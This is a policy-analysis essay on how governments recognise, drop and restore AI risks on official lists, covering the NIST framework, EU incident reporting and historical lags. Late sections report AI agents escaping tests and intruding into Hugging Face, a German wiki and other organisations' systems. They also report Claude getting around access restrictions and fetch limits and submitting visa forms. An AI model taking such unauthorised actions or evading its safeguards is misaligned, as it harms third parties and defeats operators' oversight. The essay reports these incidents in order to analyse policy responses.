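According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to concentrate its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' systems. Focusing on demonstrable risks keeps the centre from chasing every hypothetical danger, but it has the same drawback as the EU drafters' practical tests, because a risk can't be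 demonstrated until someone has studied it.

The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This can conflict with its job of identifying risks, because any new danger it found in American models would give other governments an argument for the rules it is meant to oppose.

### The instruction to NIST

On 23 July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and take out any mention of climate change, misinformation, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". NIST published the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The renaming did not affect it.

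It is hard to tell how much NIST would have to delete. CSET noted that the framework never specifically mentions misinformation, although NIST covered the subject in a 2024 companion document, its generative AI profile. The framework does ask organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. It also lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

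Bias is the most important uncertainty. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains a section on fairness with three kinds of bias:

- systemic bias, which comes from datasets, organisations and the wider society;
- computational and statistical bias, for instance when a sample doesn't represent the population;
- human-cognitive bias, which affects how people interpret what an AI system tells them.

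All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Depending on how broadly an official read "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion," they might delete the whole section or only the passages on workforce diversity.

Congress told NIST to produce the framework, and the U.S. Code requires it to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthy AI, among them "fairness, bias, ethics". NIST's legal mission also includes supporting guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias, according to the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence*. The White House can't cancel these duties with a policy plan. But NIST could meet them with a much shorter section, and the law's list of aspects does not include misinformation or climate change.

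NIST acknowledges the instruction in a notice on its website and says a revised version is in progress. But the revision was not among the recent AI announcements that NIST listed on 5 December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. Meanwhile, organisations are using the 2023 text, which still has its section on fairness. NIST promised in that text to record every change in a version table, which would let outsiders check what it had removed.

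The delay could reflect disagreement, legal caution or other priorities. NIST has been working on other AI guidance. In April 2026 it released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In November it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it.

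The contents of the revision may soon matter more. In May 2026, three House members from both parties proposed requiring federal agencies to use the framework, according to *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* (Will, 2026). If this became law, deleting something from the framework, which is now optional, would also remove it from the rules agencies must follow.

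The framework is public. In August 2026 the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell which risks it left out.

### Free speech and its limits as a reason

The White House argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy must not interfere with free speech. It wanted the AI that federal agencies buy to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It was also trying to win a race with China, and saw many rules on AI as an obstacle.

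The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation. Officials who decide what counts as false can pressure companies to suppress lawful opinions, even through a voluntary guide. People who disagree with Trump on much else share this concern. CDT Europe, for example, raised it in comments on the first draft of the EU Code.

The argument is weaker for the other two subjects. A data centre's electricity use is a measurable fact, and a company that measures it isn't censoring anyone. Discrimination can involve speech, but a medical model that misses more illnesses in one group of patients is less accurate for that group. NIST made a similar point in 2023, when it described "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable. Its framework is also voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a section on bias is unlikely to have held back American developers much.

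The administration still addressed some kinds of bias. On the day it published the plan, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy. CSET notes that the administration also asked NIST, in the plan, to check Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's positions. Both tasks require someone to decide what counts as a neutral or accurate answer, the same difficulty that made the administration suspicious of work on misinformation.

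### What happened to the risks afterwards

There is little sign that developers stopped testing for bias. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.5 that November both included results from BBQ, a standard bias test. A typical BBQ question describes an old man and a young man and asks which of them is forgetful, without giving any relevant information. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Both companies also published tests of political bias that autumn. They had a new commercial reason to do so, because federal agencies were now supposed to buy neutral models.

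The companies' continued testing is weak evidence that the official changes were harmless, because they already had the tests, which take few resources to run, and had little reason to stop. A government institute might have done harder work, such as checking how a model treats thousands of real job applicants, but there is no way to count the studies it didn't do. Smaller companies that rely on NIST's guidance could also behave differently once the revision appears.

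States and courts have dealt with AI discrimination, although they mostly began before the federal government lost interest in it. Illinois passed a law in 2024 against discriminatory uses of AI in employment, and it took effect in January 2026. Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Private lawsuits can make up for some of the neglect in federal enforcement, but applicants must first discover that software rejected them, and many never do.

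The White House has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan opposed sending federal AI funds to states with "burdensome AI regulations". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

By late 2026 some of the risks had returned under other names. In September 2025 NIST's centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. A researcher in 2023 would probably have called this a study of misinformation. But the study covers only one source of false claims, and the centre has no similar task for falsehoods that start in the United States.

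Of the removed or downgraded risks, loss of control returned most fully to official guidance. The centre did not include it among its examples of demonstrable risks, but in October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's rules or safeguards (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)).

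The Hugging Face intrusion in July probably influenced this guidance, but the work had started earlier. The Action Plan had already called for research on controlling AI systems and for standards on responding to incidents. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The administration had therefore stayed interested in the risk even though it deleted the reporting duty.

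Discrimination and climate change have had no comparable return in federal AI policy.

### What protects an entry?

A risk is hardest to remove from an official list when a statute requires its inclusion. Trump could end the reporting duty Biden created on his own because it rested on an executive order, but only Congress can remove bias from the definitions NIST has to provide. A statute does much less to ensure that agencies act on a risk. Disparate impact is still in American employment law, but federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing it.

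A measurable test seems to do more to keep a risk on companies' lists than on governments'. Developers kept running BBQ, a bias benchmark, after officials had lost interest in bias, perhaps because published scores are easy to compare and a missing one would be noticed. The British government dropped bias but kept loss of control, even though bias is easier to measure. Energy use is easier to measure than either, yet the Action Plan still downgraded environmental risks.

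An organised constituency can help keep a risk on the list. Kyle named child sexual abuse as a priority in the same letter that excluded bias. Police forces, charities and parents all want action on child sexual abuse, and no political party would defend neglecting it. The material is also illegal and relatively easy to identify, so it is hard to know which of these advantages protected it. Discrimination has well-organised campaigners too, but a constituency can protect a risk's place on the list only while the government cares what it thinks, and these campaigners had little influence over the Trump administration.

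Governments made all of these changes even though the risks appeared on other lists. Bias was in the EU's Recital 110, the G7's Hiroshima code and the international scientific report, yet the UK, the EU and the US all removed or downgraded it within about five months. But a risk deleted from one list can remain on another. For example, California's law still contains the language about models that evade control from Biden's order, which has been revoked. Companies that sell in Europe and have signed the EU Code also still have to consider discrimination, whatever NIST deletes.

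## How long does recognition take, and what makes lists slow to change?

Getting a hazard onto an official list, and then making companies act on it, usually takes far longer than revoking an order on AI risks, which a new president can do in a day. Four of the six hazards in the table had led to a legal duty or a ban by December 2026, between three and a half and 65 years after someone first described them clearly. The official entries come from adopted rules or guidance on AI, not drafts, and duties count from the day they took effect.

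| | Loss of control | Manipulation | CSAM | Psychological harm from chatbots | Multi-agent risks | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear description | 1960 (Wiener) | 2014 (Bostrom) | June 2023 (Stanford and Thorn) | 1976 (Weizenbaum) | 2019 (Manheim) | 2018 (OpenAI's charter) |
| Triggering event | None | None | December 2023 (study of LAION-5B) | October 2024 (Garcia's lawsuit) | None | None |
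| Research taxonomy or repository | 2016 (Yampolskiy) | December 2021 (Weidinger) | August 2024 (MIT) | December 2021 (Weidinger) | April 2025 (MIT) | August 2024 (MIT) |
| Developer's policy or promise | July 2023 (White House promises) | December 2023 (OpenAI) | April 2024 (Safety by Design) | October 2025 (OpenAI) | None known | 2018 (OpenAI's charter) |
| Official rules or guidance | October 2023 (Biden's order) | July 2024 (AI Act) | October 2023 (Biden's order) | July 2024 (NIST) | July 2025 (EU Code, as a tendency of models) | July 2025 (EU Code, as an example) |
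| Duty to act, or ban | August 2025 (EU) | February 2025 (EU) | December 2026 (EU) | November 2025 (New York) | None yet | None yet |
| Lag from description to duty | 65 years | 11 years | 3.5 years | 49 years | Unfinished after 7 years | Unfinished after 8 years |
| Lag from event to duty | No event | No event | 36 months | 13 months | No event | No event |

Some of these dates need qualifying. The EU's February 2025 bans cover some manipulative systems, but companies did not have to assess their models for manipulation until the duties for general-purpose models began that August, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Biden's order required reports on loss of control 22 months before the EU's duty began. The last date for CSAM marks a ban on AI systems that generate it, since the material itself was illegal long before 2026.

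### Starting the clock at a different point

From the first description of each risk, CSAM took the least time to be recognized, and chatbot harm took almost as long as loss of control. Chatbot harm took about a third as long as CSAM when measured from the event that led to the duty. Loss of control and manipulation can't be measured this way because no single event led to either duty. The Hugging Face intrusion came 11 months after the EU's duty on loss of control took effect.

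The lag also depends on which event starts the count. The EU's ban on generating CSAM was much more a response to the Grok scandal than to the Stanford study, and it took effect about 11 months after the scandal. Those 11 months are probably a better measure of how fast legislators moved, and using them would put CSAM ahead of chatbots again. For chatbots, the count could start with the Belgian death that *La Libre* reported in March 2023, which makes the lag 32 months.

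The choice of first description is just as debatable. Weizenbaum was writing about a very simple program, so it would be reasonable to start instead with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of December 2021, which cuts the lag for chatbots from 49 years to just under four. Birhane and colleagues found images of rape in a training dataset in October 2021, and starting there would lengthen the lag for CSAM to more than five years. With these two changes, chatbot harm was recognised faster than CSAM even when the lag is counted from the first description rather than from an event.

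A third option is to start counting when the technology became widely available. Legislators in 1965 could have done little about Wiener's warning, since nobody had a machine capable enough to escape control. The lag from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the EU's duty on loss of control was 33 months. This seems the fairest way to judge the legislators, but it leaves out the decades in which researchers could have prepared a definition and a test.

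For both CSAM and chatbots, officials had named the hazard two or three months before the event in the table, so the event can't have prompted the first official mention.

### Windows and focusing events

Political scientists studied delays like these long before AI. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government. He found that officials' awareness of a problem, experts' work on solutions and changes in politics develop largely independently. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, when an election, a crisis or a deadline lets someone bring the three together. The window may soon close, so people who already have a proposal have the best chance of success.

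The last months of negotiation over the AI Act were a window for getting loss of control recognized as a risk, and the Bletchley Declaration provided the wording. The multi-agent report also came out during a window, while the EU's experts were still drafting the Code. It contained a definition and a set of names, but few politicians thought there was a problem to solve. On Kingdon's account, a long lag is mostly waiting, followed by a short burst of activity.

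A weakness of the theory is that windows are much easier to identify afterwards. If a risk gets onto a list, a historian can usually find an election or deadline from around the same time, and if it doesn't, the historian can say the window was closed.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of worse harm to come), that mostly affects a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued about a law on oil spills since the mid-1970s and passed one in August 1990, 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Birkland found that disasters changed policy more when an organised group was ready to use them.

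The Hugging Face intrusion fits his definition of a focusing event well, but a teenager's death after months of private conversations with a chatbot doesn't, because the public may never hear about the chatbot. When Megan Garcia sued, officials and the public learned of her son's death at about the same time, so the lawsuit had some of the effect of a focusing event. Gradual disempowerment is very unlikely to produce such an event.

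### A comparison with asbestos

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, contains 14 histories of hazards that governments were slow to control, including asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories 33 years later, in 1931, and banned the last type of asbestos still in use 101 years after her warning, in 1999.

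Unlike Wiener, Deane was describing harm that was already happening, and people kept breathing in the dust for most of the following century. For most of the 65 years after Wiener's article, no AI system could have caused the loss of control he feared. Chatbots are closer to asbestos in this respect, because people used companion apps for years before the first law on them. Asbestos diseases also take decades to develop, which made them easier to dispute. If chatbots slowly weaken people's friendships or judgement, lawmakers may face the same difficulty.

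The agency's histories can make early warnings look more reliable than they are, because the agency chose hazards that turned out to be real. Researchers addressed this in a second volume in 2013 by reviewing 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. This supports acting early on environmental hazards, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, where many of the warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet.

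### How the EU's list can change

Companies that sign the EU's Code must look for risks beyond its four mandatory ones, so a company can add a hazard to its own list before the EU adds it to the Code. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, signatories agree to look for new risks in past incidents and near misses, and to include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. They must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and tell the AI Office how they identified the model's risks. If several companies reported the same new hazard, the Office would know, but the Code does not require it to tell other companies or add the hazard to the list.

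Incident reports could be a faster way for the Office to learn about hazards. Signatories must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident, or of finding good reason to suspect it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage;
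- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must explain the root cause as far as it can, including any safeguards that failed. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and stresses that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

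These rules cover more than the four mandatory risks. Public mental health is only an example on the Code's list, but a signatory that suspected its chatbot had contributed to a suicide would have ten days to report it. The Office could learn of discrimination in the same way, if a model's bias led to a breach of equality law. Incident reports might therefore provide evidence for moving an example onto the mandatory list.

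But they can only do this for harms that count as serious incidents. The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that it is vague in places and leaves many terms undefined. An AI agent that escapes from a test and does little damage may not qualify. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

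OpenAI has since reported at least one incident that caused no damage, in which its AI hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes this as the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Other companies might not report a similar incident, because the Code requires them to take near misses into account but not to report each one separately. The AI Office would hear of a near miss mainly if it was connected to a serious incident, or if the company had to update its report on a model because the near miss undermined its case that the model was safe.

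### Waiting for a review

The EU has to revise the Code itself to change the four mandatory risks. When the final version came out, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in "very rare and exceptional cases". Torchio and Goodgeri report that the next review is due by 2027. They want the EU to use that review to put more risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, on the list.

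If reviews happen every two years, a hazard that researchers describe a month after one review has to wait 23 months for the next, plus any time needed for drafting and consultation. Models change a lot in that time. However, the chairs wanted regular reviews partly so that companies could predict them. Constant revision would give developers less time to build tests and make it harder for regulators to compare results from year to year. A list that changed after every scandal would also favour the hazards that attract the most press coverage.

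An emergency update could deal with a sudden danger, but someone would have to notice it first. The chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" in the AI Office to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They blamed a lack of staff and constant deadlines, and proposed a separate foresight unit. Such a unit might shorten the lag more than an extra review would, because a review does little about a hazard the reviewers don't know about.

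Changing a law takes longer still. The Commission must consider every year whether the AI Act's list of banned practices needs amending, but only the Council and Parliament can amend it. They were able to ban CSAM generators within a year of the Grok scandal partly because they were already considering a bill to amend the Act.

### What incident databases miss

The best-known public records of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's monitor uses AI to find and summarise incidents in the news. These databases can show list-makers that a hazard has already caused harm, and which systems were involved. The EU's Code calls for signatories to review incident databases when they look for serious incidents, so gaps in the databases can carry over into companies' assessments.

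Incident databases leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September, records that Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and missed this case. It found the case in August while gathering transcripts for outside evaluators, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had all the records and still took seven months to notice the intrusion, so a database built on news reports was unlikely to find it sooner.

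The databases also miss gradual harms and harms that the victims never find out about. They don't record how often people use AI without incident, so a rise in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own requirement. But the EU treats companies' reports to the AI Office as confidential, so outside researchers may not be able to use them to argue for adding a risk to a list.

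### The incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The company listed four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026):

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms;
- getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
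- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

The White House responded the same day. Its new task force on advanced AI announced that companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, which it said was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this demand was the task force's first action. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

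Officials took a day to respond, but Anthropic did not find the incidents until late September, more than four months after the first visa application. Neither faster rule-making nor the EU's reporting deadlines would have shortened that delay. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and these incidents probably weren't serious enough to require reporting.

The incidents changed what the White House expected companies to do about a risk already on several lists, but did not create a new category. The demand partly replaced the reporting duty that Trump had revoked 21 months earlier, but it was weaker because the task force did not specify any penalties. Responding quickly was also unusually easy in this case because the government's own website was involved and officials had been dealing with similar incidents all summer.

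China's standards committee took only two months after the Hugging Face intrusion to expand its framework's coverage of loss of control. Companies can also move quickly. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. After the earlier intrusions, the company had already built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

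Enforcing the law has taken longer. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's intrusions, and it was still assessing their replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Loss of control is on the EU's mandatory list, but a formal case may be needed to settle whether the duty applies inside a laboratory.

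### Too few cases for an average

The four completed lags in the table average about 32 years, but none of them is close to that average. Six cases are too few to estimate how long recognition typically takes, especially when a different starting point can change the answer by decades. An earlier document could also turn up for almost any entry. The cases aren't independent, since the same governments and companies appear in most of them and ChatGPT drew attention to nearly all of these hazards at once.

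The bigger problem is that the table leaves out every hazard that researchers described and officials ignored, since each of the six reached at least one official document. Gradual disempowerment is one of the missing hazards, though it at least has a name and a January 2025 paper to count from. Others may be in old articles that nobody cites. Some of those warnings were probably wrong, and officials were right to ignore them. Measuring neglect properly would require collecting old warnings without knowing how they turned out, then judging which ones deserved a response.
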